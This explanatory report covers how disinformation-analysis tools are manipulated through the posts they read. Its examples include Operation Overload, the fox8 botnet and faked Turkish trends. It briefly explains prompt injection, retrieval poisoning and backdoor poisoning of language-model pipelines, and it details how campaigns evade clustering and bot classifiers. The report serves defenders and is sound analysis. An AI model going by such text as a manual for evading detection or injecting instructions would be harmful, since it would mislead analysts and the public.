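# How disinformation-analysis tools can be manipulated by the material they analyse

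## What disinformation-analysis tools do and how their input can be used against them

A disinformation-analysis tool is software that reads online material and reports on false claims, fake accounts, coordinated campaigns or narratives that are spreading. A narrative is a claim or storyline that many posts express in different words. It is narrower than a topic. *From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) gives "Climate" as a topic and "Climate solutions won't work" as a narrative, because the second is a full sentence that a reader can agree or disagree with.

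People build disinformation-analysis tools because there is too much material to read by hand. *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity* (Inman, 2025) describes a project in which 112 researchers manually identified 456 narratives. They then had over 30 million tweets to sort, so they used keyword searches, which misclassified some of the tweets.

Arbiter, from the nonprofit research lab SimPPL, is a current example from journalism. When a reporter types in a question, the software picks search terms, groups similar posts, extracts their claims and tracks those claims across eight platforms, according to *AI tool Arbiter tracks emerging disinformation* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Its users include the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the Argentine fact-checkers Chequeado and the Philippine news site Rappler.

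Governments have their own services. VIGINUM, which France Télévisions describes as a technical service attached to France's Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, has looked for foreign information manipulation since July 2021. It has published the code for *D3lta*, a program that finds duplicated text. Britain is planning a similar service. Martin (2026), in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*, reports that in September 2026 the prime minister ordered work on a national centre. Two months later its remit was still undefined, which Alliance4Europe criticises in *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026). CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a tool for police officers called VIGILANT, and the French IT firm Sopra Steria is developing a tool for companies. Social media platforms run their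 own systems to find and remove fake accounts. More ambitious tools exist only as proposals, such as the automatic context notes and reliability scores in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025).

### One rumour, from first post to published finding

In an invented example, people are posting that the council of a city called Aldmouth has secretly sold the city's reservoir to a foreign company. In fact, the council has signed a ten-year maintenance contract with a firm whose parent company is abroad. Of the ten thousand accounts discussing the reservoir, a hundred belong to a hidden campaign, and the rest belong to residents, journalists and people who enjoy arguing.

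The tool first collects posts that mention Aldmouth, the reservoir or the council, usually through a platform's API, the official channel through which one program requests data from another. GIJN's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* (2026) lists three sources of data for Arbiter: APIs, academic data sets and companies that copy posts off the platforms for a fee. APIs limit how much data can be requested, so the tool works from a sample, and later steps cannot analyse posts outside it. Suppose the Aldmouth sample contains 25,000 posts.

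The next job is to group them into narratives, and most current tools do this with language models. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict words, often by filling in blanks, which can then summarise a text or follow instructions about it. In one pipeline that Upravitelev and colleagues tested, a language model first extracts the claims from each document. A second model turns each claim into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the angle between two arrows measures how far apart the meanings are. The usual score is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A clustering algorithm groups claims that lie close together, and a language model writes a one-sentence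 label for each cluster. The embeddings of "They've flogged our water" and "Council signs away reservoir in secret deal" should be close together even though the two texts share no words and a keyword search for "reservoir" would find only the second. Aldmouth now has a cluster of 4,000 posts labelled "The council secretly sold the reservoir", along with smaller ones about water bills and fishing permits.

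Then the tool checks the accounts with a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled by people to sort items into fixed categories, in this case genuine and fake. The classifier typically gives each account a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an account counts as fake. *Analysing Multidisciplinary Approaches to Fight Large-Scale Digital Influence Operations* (Arroyo, Mata Milla and colleagues, 2025) lists interactions, the timing of posts, connections and shared content as the evidence for such a judgement, and the account's owner controls most of that evidence.

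The tool also compares accounts with one another, because some look suspicious only when seen together. It does this to detect coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Grégoire (2021) notes in *The Impact Assessment* that the term has never had a clear definition and varies from platform to platform. One clue is similar wording. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) compares the embeddings of Telegram messages and treats highly similar pairs as copy-paste reposts, which the platform's own forwarding records would miss. Another clue is timing. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, counts it as a strong signal of inauthentic coordination when a cluster of accounts on X and TikTok share the same complex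 narrative simultaneously. That seems too hasty, since many unconnected people can react to the same event at once, for example just after a council meeting ends.

To check the claim itself, the tool gets evidence by retrieval. It searches a collection of documents, or the open web, for passages relevant to a question, then gives both the passages and the question to a language model. If the search finds the council's minutes and the contract, the model has enough evidence to rate the claim about the sale false. But Aldmouth's reservoir may be a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that whoever publishes first dominates the search results.

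Attribution means saying who is behind the activity, and it is the task software helps with least. Context.ro (2026), a Romanian newsroom, describes 128 accounts posting identical content. That looks like coordination, but whether a state or a business paid for it, or it arose spontaneously, is "an editorial judgement, not an algorithm output". Technical traces can also mislead. Arroyo and colleagues describe residential proxies, services that route traffic through ordinary people's home connections, and point out that an operator can use them to appear to be in another country that has a plausible interest in the story.

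In the last step, an analyst writes the report, often from a language model's draft. The analyst might write that a network of a given number of accounts pushed a false claim in 4,000 posts, probably on behalf of a particular sponsor. Every number and every mistake in that sentence comes from an earlier step. If the grouping step wrongly included 1,500 posts about water bills, the total is wrong and will stay wrong unless somebody goes back and reads the posts. Peter Benzoni, who developed the Information Laundromat, a program for finding websites that share content or technical fingerprints, told GIJN that it works best for generating leads and is "not supposed to automate your investigation."

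### Why hostile input is a different problem from error

Many errors in disinformation analysis occur without anyone trying to cause them. Upravitelev and colleagues found that, on a corpus with two prominent topics, clustering at default settings could reduce one of them to 2% of the generated labels, while a method based on networks of linked claims kept both. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) found that the Telegram channel rybar had the most self-similar posts of any source on most of the events it covered. An analyst relying on that measure alone might have reported a coordinated network, even though all the posts came from a single channel.

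*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, covers only deliberate attacks and excludes ordinary failures of this kind. The distinction is useful to a buyer because the rate of ordinary errors can be measured. A buyer can check a thousand posts by hand, count the tool's mistakes, and expect about the same error rate on next month's posts.

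A tool's error rate in testing stops being a reliable guide once some of the posts come from people who know, or guess, that a tool is reading. They can try ten wordings, keep the one that passes and use it everywhere, so a mistake the tool made once in a thousand test posts then recurs throughout their campaign. Encouraging test results call for the same caution. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) planted machine-written messages in real data and recovered clear campaign patterns by combining the scores of single messages across users, time windows and topics. But those campaigns were created for the experiment, and an opponent who had read the paper would write different ones.

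Attacks vary in how much the attacker needs to know about the system. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. D3lta is open source, so the operators of a campaign can run their own posts through it before publishing them. Open code also lets outside researchers check VIGINUM's work, which is a good reason to publish it despite this risk. If a tool is closed, operators can still post, wait, and see which accounts disappear. Much of modern cryptography rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but the learning algorithms in common use have no such proofs, so their defences tend to rest on what has worked so far.

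### What an attacker may want

Steering a tool means changing its output by planting or altering the material it analyses. The attack budget is what an attacker must spend or control to steer the tool, measured in accounts, posts, ratings, pages or money. Attackers have at least five aims, and a defence against one can make another easier to achieve.

The most familiar aim is to avoid detection. The operators of the hundred Aldmouth accounts use a language model to reword each post, and they spread the posts over three days, so a check for duplicate text within a short window finds nothing.

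Others want the tool to find their narrative and overestimate its popularity. One man with thirty accounts could publish 3,000 variations on the reservoir story, pushing it to the top of the tool's weekly chart, and a newspaper might then report a wave of public anger. EBU Spotlight's *Unmasking the operators*, a guide for journalists, describes this practice as giving false narratives the illusion of popularity. Tools that look for stories early are more exposed to it. Abu-Fadel recounts Arbiter's best-known success, in which a Mongolian editor asked about a court ruling and the tool brought up several small Facebook accounts suggesting that lawmakers might turn to libel and defamation provisions. She dismissed the idea, but weeks later parliament announced a working group on those issues. The same example shows that several small accounts were enough to put a story in front of an editor.

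An attacker can also make genuine people look like a coordinated campaign. Suppose the residents' protest is organic, meaning that they are acting on their own account. A supporter of the council sets up fifty accounts with foreign-looking names that repeat the residents' posts word for word. The tool links everyone who used those sentences and labels the protest a foreign operation. Activity staged so that somebody else gets the blame is called a false flag. In one real case, Project Birmingham, American operatives made it look as if Russian accounts backed a Senate candidate in Alabama in 2017.

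Sometimes the aim is to make a tool rate a false claim as true or a true claim as false. For example, someone might put up six websites that resemble local news, each describing a bill of sale for the reservoir. A tool that searches the web for evidence could then rate the false claim that the reservoir was sold as true. If the pages instead deny that the council signed anything, the tool could mark an accurate article about the maintenance contract as false.

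Finally, an attacker may only want to keep the people who run the tool busy, whatever it concludes. Forty new reservoir rumours a day, each with a plausible document attached, will occupy a team of two for as long as they keep arriving. Arroyo and colleagues call this infoxication, an overload of false or subtly false material planted where analysts look for open sources. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish integrity violations, which force a wrong output, from availability breakdowns, which deny others timely and reliable service. The flood of rumours is closest to an availability breakdown, although the software may keep running normally while only the staff fall behind.

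Separate accounts can pursue separate aims at once. A loud, clumsy network that analysts catch on Monday makes decent cover for a quiet one.

### Attacks on what a model learned and on what it reads today

These attacks can be divided by when they happen, which affects how the damage can be repaired. Data poisoning means planting material in the data from which a model learns. For example, the makers of an account classifier might retrain it every spring on accounts that human reviewers have labelled. An attacker could run several hundred bland accounts for a year, so that the reviewers label them genuine and the new classifier learns that similar accounts are harmless. The attacker would then start the campaign in the summer.

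An attack at use changes a model's input without changing the model. Vassilev and colleagues call it evasion when the attacker alters an item so that a trained model misjudges it, as in the reworded Aldmouth posts. Prompt injection and retrieval poisoning are newer attacks at use. In prompt injection, the attacker places text in the material to be analysed, and a language model wrongly treats that text as an instruction. In retrieval poisoning, the attacker plants pages so that a system that searches for evidence finds them and treats them as reliable. The pages may be on the web for months, but they affect the system only when it searches.

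Anyone who can post can attack a tool while it is in use, but they have to repeat the attack for every item. The defender can often undo the attack by deleting a page or excluding an account and running the analysis again. Poisoning takes patience and some luck, since the planted examples must get into the training set. Once they do, the fault affects every customer of that model and lasts until somebody finds the bad examples and retrains without them. Backdoor poisoning requires access to both the training data and the tool's input, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later puts the same pattern into the posts meant to evade detection.

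When a tool keeps learning from its users' ratings, the material it analyses later becomes part of its training data, so the two are not fully separate.

### True positives, false positives and precision

Three figures measure how well a tool finds fake accounts, and sellers do not always quote the one a buyer needs. The true-positive rate is the share of fake accounts that the tool flags. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake.

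Precision depends on how common fakes are. If a vendor tests a classifier on 10,000 accounts, half of them fake, and it flags 90% of the fakes and 2% of the genuine accounts, then 4,500 of its 4,600 flags are right, a precision of 98%. In Aldmouth, only 100 of the 10,000 accounts are fake. At the same rates, the classifier flags 90 of them and 198 of the 9,900 genuine accounts, so fewer than a third of its flags are right.

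This assumes nobody is attacking the classifier. The last two rows of the table below each add an attack. In one, the campaign rewrites its posts, and the classifier now flags only 30 of its accounts. In the other, someone circulates a ready-made protest text, and the classifier flags all 300 additional residents who paste it.

| Situation (10,000 accounts) | Fakes flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
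|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's test, half of them fake | 4,500 | 100 | 90% | 2% | 98% |
| Aldmouth, 100 fake | 90 | 198 | 90% | 2% | 31% |
| Aldmouth, campaign rewrites its posts | 30 | 198 | 30% | 2% | 13% |
| Aldmouth, residents paste a planted text | 90 | 498 | 90% | 5% | 15% |

Raising the threshold would flag fewer residents but miss more of the campaign. A high threshold therefore helps an attacker who wants to stay hidden, while a low one helps an attacker who wants residents flagged. The right setting depends on which attacker the tool is facing, and the people who set it usually do not know.

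## Collecting posts and measuring the size of a narrative

The Aldmouth figures are for a tool with access to all 10,000 accounts discussing the reservoir. A real tool has only the posts that its collection method finds, and the people who write posts can partly control which ones it finds.

### Ways to collect posts

Most tools start by searching for keywords. An attacker can keep posts out of the search by misspelling the keyword or putting the text inside an image, and can get unrelated posts into it by adding the keyword to them. The analyst also has to know the keyword in advance. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019), a study of faked trending topics on Turkish Twitter, points out that a bot detector that gathers tweets by keyword would miss a slogan that trends only once, because nobody would think to search for it beforehand.

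Searching by location to find posts from real residents can increase the share of fakes in a sample. In the archive that Elmas and colleagues used, tweets about faked trends made up 25% of all tweets but 78% of those with a location attached. The locations were invented too. Bots that gave at least two would have had to travel an average of 24,582 kilometres in about a week.

Collecting posts from a fixed list of accounts avoids having to guess which words a narrative will use, but the list goes out of date. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) mapped 100 accounts on X that belonged to a pro-Russian campaign aimed at journalists and fact-checkers. The operators typically created new accounts days or weeks before using them, and accounts often went quiet after planting one or two fakes. A list compiled in March would have missed much of what the campaign did in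 April. At least 20 of the accounts were older ones that the operators had repurposed, in some cases apparently by hacking them. One had a photo of a teenager from Puerto Rico and had posted nothing for nine years, and an account like that could already be on an analyst's list of ordinary local users.

A tool can also begin with one suspicious post and follow its links, forwards and mentions. This finds accounts that a keyword search would miss, but it lets whoever wrote the first post choose where the tool looks next. Mentions are especially unreliable because a reply on X automatically tags every account that the original post mentioned. Atanasova and colleagues call bystanders tagged this way "collaterals", and a tool that treats each mention as a connection would count them as part of the campaign's network.

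The last method is to ask the public for tips. Tips bring in material from emails and private chats that no API covers, which makes them valuable to fact-checkers. They are also the easiest channel to manipulate, since a manipulator needs only a free email account.

### Operation Overload

In January 2024 the activist group Antibot4Navalny and the news agency AFP described a set of accounts on X that kept asking Western media to check anti-Ukrainian stories. They called the operation Matryoshka. Atanasova and colleagues, who work for the Finnish company CheckFirst and the research organisation Reset Tech, then found that fact-checkers were receiving the same stories by email, and renamed the campaign Operation Overload to reflect this mix of public and private channels. They concluded that its main purpose was to overwhelm fact-checkers and disinformation researchers.

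Each story went through the same stages. The operators posted a fake video or image on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on websites aligned with the Kremlin. On X, one account posted the fake and another replied to newsrooms and fact-checkers with the link. One account sent 128 such replies to more than 140 organisations within a few hours. Finally, someone posing as a concerned citizen emailed the links to fact-checkers and asked them to check the story.

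By then a fact-checker who searched for the story would find it on several platforms and could reasonably conclude that it was spreading on its own. The operators also combined formats, for instance by putting a doctored photo of graffiti inside a fake screenshot of a newspaper article about it. Atanasova and colleagues call this content amalgamation. They examined 53 graffiti photos for forgery and found signs of it in 42, although the signs were weak in ten of those.

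The 2024 report drew on 221 emails, most of them identical, that 20 organisations had received since August 2023. According to CheckFirst's summary of *Operation Overload*, the campaign had also used nearly 2,400 tweets to target over 800 organisations in more than 75 countries. CheckFirst's summary of the 2025 *Operation Overload* report lists over 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes since September 2024, with the stolen identities of more than 180 people and institutions. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports 587 fakes in eight months (about 70 a month), up from 230 in the year to June 2024 (about 20 a month), and says the operators made most of the newer ones with AI tools. The email totals are harder to compare because they probably depend on how many recipients passed theirs on.

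The debunks gave the operators a good deal of coverage. For about 50 of the fakes, Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and by media reporting on the fact-checks. One story that they charted post by post spread most when the debunks came out, then stopped spreading apart from occasional reposts weeks later. In February 2024, a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails with an assessment of the stories. The sender politely accepted it, then asked whether as many people as possible could see CORRECTIV's work.

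Staff behind a separate Russian operation also seem to have valued debunks. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) describes hacked correspondence in which they filed reposts of a false story about a yacht, along with attempts to debunk it, in a folder meant for the Russian Presidential Administration.

Not all 250 articles were a response to the emails. Ukrainian fact-checkers were among the most active, and because they follow Russian channels, they would probably have found many of the fakes without the emails. But a tool that counts press coverage towards the size of a narrative would have counted all 250 articles, including those written to stop the narrative from spreading.

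It is less clear how much of its targets' time the campaign took up. Debunk.org's *Operation “Overload”* analyses 120 emails that the organisation received and describes the impact as significant, but on its busiest days in June 2024 Debunk.org got four emails. Investigating four emails can still take a morning, and at first people did investigate them. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian fact-checker Faktograf told SEE Check, for *Operation Overload in SEE*, that the first few emails looked like legitimate inquiries. In Montenegro, Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje regretted the wasted minutes but did not think the emails had disrupted the newsroom as a whole.

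SEE Check found that the effect on fact-checkers in Southeast Europe had since faded considerably, even though the emails kept coming. Fact-checkers had warned one another and learned to recognise the emails' style, with their links, attachments and words like "scandal" and "shock". Vesna Radojević of the Serbian site Raskrikavanje thought communication between newsrooms had helped most. She also worried that people who receive harmless links for months will eventually click on one that installs spyware. A newsroom that has learned to ignore excited emails from strangers may also ignore a genuine tip.

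The campaign had less success with the public. Bots supplied most of the likes and shares for 134 of the 135 campaign posts that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, examined, according to Oremus and Jiménez's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025). The exception, a fake celebrity news video about the American aid agency USAID, passed 4 million views after Elon Musk reposted it. In the following quarter, X removed 73% of the posts in ISD's sample, up from 20%, according to ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025). Analysts saw no notable engagement from real users with the rest.

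Despite this, the Matryoshka campaign was still active before the Spanish election of 29 November 2026. *La operación rusa ‘Matrioska’ lanza una campaña para interferir en las elecciones* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, reports that the campaign's accounts were posting videos that imitated the newspapers El País and El Mundo. Maldita.es still lists requests for verification among the campaign's methods. The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that the bots were claiming that elections could not rescue Europe's economies and that Spain should leave the European Union.

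People running a tool should use tips as leads, counting forty identical emails as one lead, and keep them out of any measure of a narrative's size. If someone emails to say that a story is all over the internet, they should check whether anyone unconnected to the links in the email was discussing it before the email arrived.

### Access to platform data in 2026

Outsiders need the platforms' data to do that check, and this data has become harder to get. X ended free access to its API in 2023 and now charges for it. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a dashboard that journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta designed the replacement, the Meta Content Library, for academic and nonprofit researchers who apply for access, which left out most commercial newsrooms.

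By contrast, Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing access to public data. Both provisions require researchers to be independent of commercial interests. A company therefore cannot use either one to supply data for a tool it sells, so buyers should ask vendors how they obtain the posts they analyse.

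Even paid monitoring services may return incomplete data. Atanasova and colleagues used two commercial services and obtained complete activity data for only 35 of their 100 X accounts. X had restricted the visibility of some accounts, which prevented the services from collecting their posts, and had suspended others before the researchers could reach them. The missing accounts are unlikely to be a random sample. Those that remained may have been better at evading X's checks, so conclusions about the campaign's behaviour may best describe its more careful accounts.

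A small sample is also easier to distort, particularly if the attacker can guess how the tool selects posts. Suppose Aldmouth residents write 2,000 posts in an hour and the campaign writes 300. The campaign's share of all posts is 13%. The tool's budget covers only 500 posts an hour, and it collects the newest 500 on the hour. If the campaign publishes all 300 of its posts in the last minute, its share of the sample could rise to 60%. Choosing posts at random would prevent this, and collecting at unpredictable times would partly prevent it.

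Random samples can miss small attacks altogether. In a 1% sample, a burst of 100 posts leaves one post on average and none 37% of the time. Elmas and colleagues worked from a 1% archive of Twitter and needed at least four suspicious deleted posts to recognise an attack, which corresponds to about 400 posts on the platform. By the same arithmetic, an attack of exactly 400 posts would leave fewer than four posts in the sample about 43% of the time.

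### Trends faked with deleted posts

Elmas and colleagues discovered an attack they call ephemeral astroturfing, which exploits the delay between a platform counting posts and anyone looking at them. Astroturfing means faking grassroots support. Many accounts under one person's control post the same keyword at about the same time, each adding enough filler to get past the spam filter. They then delete the posts, usually within ten minutes. Twitter updated its list of trends every five minutes but did not check whether the posts it had counted still existed. In 71% of the attacks, the accounts had deleted all the posts before the keyword reached the list.

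To see how it worked from the inside, the researchers signed up a new account for a free-followers scheme that they suspected of stealing passwords. Over six months, somebody else used the account to post and delete 563 tweets. The filler was random words from a Turkish dictionary, which made it easy to recognise. A simple classifier then looked for keywords where accounts had deleted at least four tweets of this sort and more than 45% of all such tweets. On test data it found 98.9% of the attacked trends with no false alarms.

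The classifier found over 19,000 attacked keywords and more than 108,000 participating accounts in tweets from June 2015 to September 2019. Some of the accounts belonged to real people who kept using them, unaware that they were also taking part in attacks. In the summer of 2019, attacked keywords made up on average 47% of the top five trends in Turkey and 20% of the top ten worldwide. About 95% of the attacks succeeded, though this figure may be too high because weak attacks leave little trace in a 1% sample of tweets. An attacked keyword typically reached the trends list about five minutes after the posts appeared, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other keywords.

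Real people took up some of these slogans. An advertisement for a café attracted only bots, but a slogan supporting Ekrem İmamoğlu, a candidate in the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election, began with an attack and then caught on with popular accounts and the wider public. So did a slogan demanding that Syrians leave Turkey, which started a real controversy. A tool that began collecting posts an hour after either attack would have found thousands of genuine people and no bots. Its description of the conversation would have been accurate, but the posts it collected would not have shown how the conversation started.

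The researchers told Twitter about the attacks in July 2019 and again in June 2020, and the attacks were still going on in February 2021. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) adds that the attackers reused the same sets of accounts, which defenders could look for. These figures are too old to show how many of X's trends are fake now, but the weakness affects any chart that counts posts without checking that they still exist, including one in a disinformation-analysis tool. The obvious defence is to collect posts continuously and record deletions. But platforms' terms often require developers to erase posts that users have deleted, so a tool may be able to keep only the time of a deletion and a count.

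### How posts become narratives, and how to change the result

Once the tool has turned the claims into embeddings, the groups it forms and the labels it gives them depend on all the posts in the collection. An attacker can therefore change how the tool describes somebody else's posts without editing those posts.

The simplest way to shift a group of posts is to flood it. Suppose 400 residents each post that the council should publish the reservoir contract, while a campaign posts that the council secretly sold the reservoir. The claims are related, so their embeddings point in fairly similar directions, say 40 degrees apart. A common kind of clustering represents each group by its average direction. If the group includes 40 campaign posts, the average lies about 3 degrees from the residents' claim. If it includes 600, the average lies 24 degrees from the residents' claim and 16 from the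 campaign's.

If the labelling model then reads the twenty posts nearest the average, all twenty will come from the campaign. The label will be "The council secretly sold the reservoir", and the tool will count 400 people who asked for a document as spreading a falsehood.

A campaign can hide a narrative by splitting it into different versions. Many clustering programs have a minimum group size and discard anything smaller as noise. If the minimum is 50, a campaign can divide 600 posts among fifteen versions of the story, each with a different villain and motive, and none of the fifteen groups of 40 will appear in the results. Rewording the story may not be enough to split it, because embeddings are designed to place different wordings of one claim close together. Splitting also makes the campaign less effective, since people are less likely to remember a story that keeps changing.

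An attacker can also merge two narratives with a few posts. A tool might link any two claims whose cosine similarity is above 0.8 and treat everything connected by a chain of links as one narrative. If a claim about the reservoir sale and a complaint about water bills lie 60 degrees apart, their cosine similarity is 0.5 and the tool does not link them. A post claiming that bills went up because of the sale might lie halfway between them, 30 degrees from each, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to both. That post joins the two groups, so the tool now counts everyone complaining about their bill towards the reservoir rumour. Methods that look for densely connected groups are harder to manipulate this way, because a few bridging posts do not densely connect two groups.

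Clusters can also form around the wrong feature when nobody is attacking the clustering. Atanasova and colleagues sorted the Operation Overload emails into five topics with non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Four topics concerned subjects such as graffiti in France or the Olympics. The keywords of the fifth included "check", "really", "true", "hello" and "hi", which came from the polite request that accompanied the operators' stories. This topic was useful for recognising the campaign, but an analyst who wanted a list of narratives would have had to discard it.

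Content amalgamation also makes it harder to measure a narrative's size. When a video, a graffiti photo and a fake screenshot all tell the same story, a text-only tool may not connect them, and a tool that can process all three may count the story three times.

Several precautions make these attacks harder. The tool can remove near-identical posts before clustering and add them back when it counts, so that copies do not move the average. It can limit how many posts from one account it uses to form the groups. It can also give the labelling model posts chosen at random from different accounts instead of those nearest the centre. In the flooding example, a random sample of twenty posts would include about eight from residents, and a careful label would mention both claims, or an analyst would notice that the group should be split in two. A campaign can still get around all of these precautions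 if it has a language model and several hundred accounts.

### Posts, accounts and effective sources

A tool may measure a narrative's size by counting posts, accounts, independent sources or views, and these counts can differ enormously. The video that Musk shared was just one of 135 posts, but it was the campaign's one real success in terms of views. Views and likes are also unreliable because an attacker can buy them. ISD found TikTok accounts from the campaign with more likes than views, and a bot network on X that delivered all its reposts within a single minute.

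Suppose one narrative in Aldmouth has 1,000 posts. Twenty accounts run by the same people wrote 600 of them, 30 each, and 400 residents wrote one each. The simplest measure is the number of accounts, 420, which makes the conversation look broad.

A better measure allows for some accounts posting much more than others. Take each account's share of the posts, square it, add up the squares and divide one by the total. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. If 100 accounts post equally often the answer is 100, and if one account dominates it approaches one. Here each linked account has a share of 0.03 and each resident a share of 0.001:

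1 ÷ (20 × 0.03² + 400 × 0.001²) = 1 ÷ 0.0184 ≈ 54 effective accounts

If the twenty accounts are known to be linked, the tool can treat them as one source with a share of 0.6. The sum becomes 0.36 + 0.0004, and the effective number of sources drops to 2.8. But methods for finding linked accounts make errors, and the table shows the result if the tool also links residents to the campaign, for example because they pasted the same protest text.

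| How the tool groups the accounts | Sources | Effective sources | Posts from unlinked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accounts linked | 420 | 54 | 1,000 |
| The 20 campaign accounts linked | 401 | 2.8 | 400 |
| 200 residents wrongly linked to them as well | 201 | 1.6 | 200 |
| All 400 residents wrongly linked to them | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the tool doesn't count 400 people whose posts are still in the database, and it attributes the whole controversy to the invention of one operator. The number of effective sources gives little warning of this because it falls only from 2.8 to 1, and an editor would probably read both figures as "mostly fake". The change is clearer in the last column, which falls from 400 to zero.

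The effective-sources figure is also easy to lower on purpose. If the campaign writes 3,600 posts instead of 600, the figure falls from 2.8 to 1.2, even though the same number of residents are saying the same things. Someone who wants to discredit the residents can therefore repeat their claims in many posts from accounts that the tool is sure to link. The count of posts from unlinked accounts stays at 400 however many posts the campaign writes. To raise it, an attacker needs accounts that the tool fails to link, which are harder to produce than extra posts.

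Sampling can hide the concentration. A 1% sample of this narrative has about ten posts, six of them from the campaign. In almost nine out of ten such samples, those six come from five or six different accounts, so the sample looks like nine or ten people who each posted about once. An analyst who sees a suspicious narrative in a small sample should collect all recent posts from the accounts involved before estimating the narrative's size.

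It also helps to calculate the size twice, once linking only accounts with strong evidence against them and once linking every suspected account. If the first calculation leaves 400 posts from unlinked accounts and the second leaves 20, analysts should report the size as 20 to 400 posts. They should also read a sample of the 380 posts that only the second calculation excludes before calling their authors fake.

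## Judging whether accounts are genuine

An account can be fake in some respects and genuine in others. A newspaper's feed may be fully automated without deceiving anyone. Someone posing as an Aldmouth resident may write every post by hand, and a real resident may ask a chatbot to write a complaint about the water bill. Much of the research is only about detecting bots, meaning accounts that software controls at least in part. A tool based on that research may flag the newspaper and miss the impostor.

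### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, describe a botnet (a group of bots under common control) that they found because its operator had been careless. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request, and found it in posts from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output, but some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to those sites, concluded that the accounts probably belonged to one network, and named it fox8. The network mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

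Individually, the accounts seemed ordinary. Most were more than seven years old. They had 74 followers on average, posted selfies stolen from other sites, and mixed original posts with replies and reposts. Botometer, a widely used bot detector, calculates a score from 0 to 5 using over 1,000 features of an account. With a threshold of 2.5, it identified almost none of the accounts as bots. Its developers had trained the version used before ChatGPT came out.

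The accounts looked stranger as a group than individually. Each followed about 13 of the others, with little variation, but follower counts among real people vary widely. Any two of the accounts were also about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group that had posted the same ChatGPT phrase.

A simple filter for that phrase would have hidden the whole network from Yang and Menczer's search. Datasets of real bots therefore contain mostly bots whose operators made mistakes, and a detector that does well on those may do worse on others.

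### What each signal costs to fake

The table lists the signals roughly from easiest to hardest to fake. It separates the parts of a profile that the owner fills in from those that build up over time.

| Signal | What the attacker needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language | A language model to write or reword posts | Almost nothing |
| Name, photo and biography | Invented details and a generated or stolen picture | Almost nothing |
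| Posting rhythm | Irregular timing and fewer posts per account | Low, but a campaign then needs more accounts |
| Account age and history | Years of waiting, or old accounts bought or hacked | Moderate for each account |
| Change over time | Steady habits before and during the campaign | Moderate, and it rules out a sudden start |
| Network | Follows and replies from established, genuine people | High, though links among the attacker's own accounts are cheap |

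*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared signals that are easy to fake with signals that are harder to fake on 2,432 Twitter accounts. It measured the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bot a higher bot score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used biographies and posts reached 0.83. One that used account data such as age, follower counts and the form of the username reached 0.977, and combining the two added almost nothing.

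Katyal then rewrote the bots' tweets so that they had about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human tweets. The text classifier's score on the test accounts fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal directly changed the text measurements to resemble those of humans, the score fell to 0.466, which is worse than guessing. The account-data classifier's score could not change, because neither attack altered the data it used.

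The 0.977 is probably too optimistic as well. In Katyal's data, 46% of the humans but only 1% of the bots had a verified badge, and a badge is much weaker evidence now that platforms sell them. The bot accounts were also almost three years newer than the human accounts on average. An operator who used old accounts, like those in fox8, would remove that difference, and Katyal acknowledges that such accounts are for sale.

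Some popular rules of thumb for spotting bots are less reliable than they sound. Experts quoted in Marketing Brew's *Will bots end social listening as we know it?* suggest looking for new accounts, usernames with lots of numbers and letters, and very frequent posting. In Katyal's data, the bots averaged 26 posts a day and the humans 5, but both groups varied so much that posting rate alone was a poor guide to whether a given account was a bot. Digits made up 4% of the average bot's username and 3% of the average human's.

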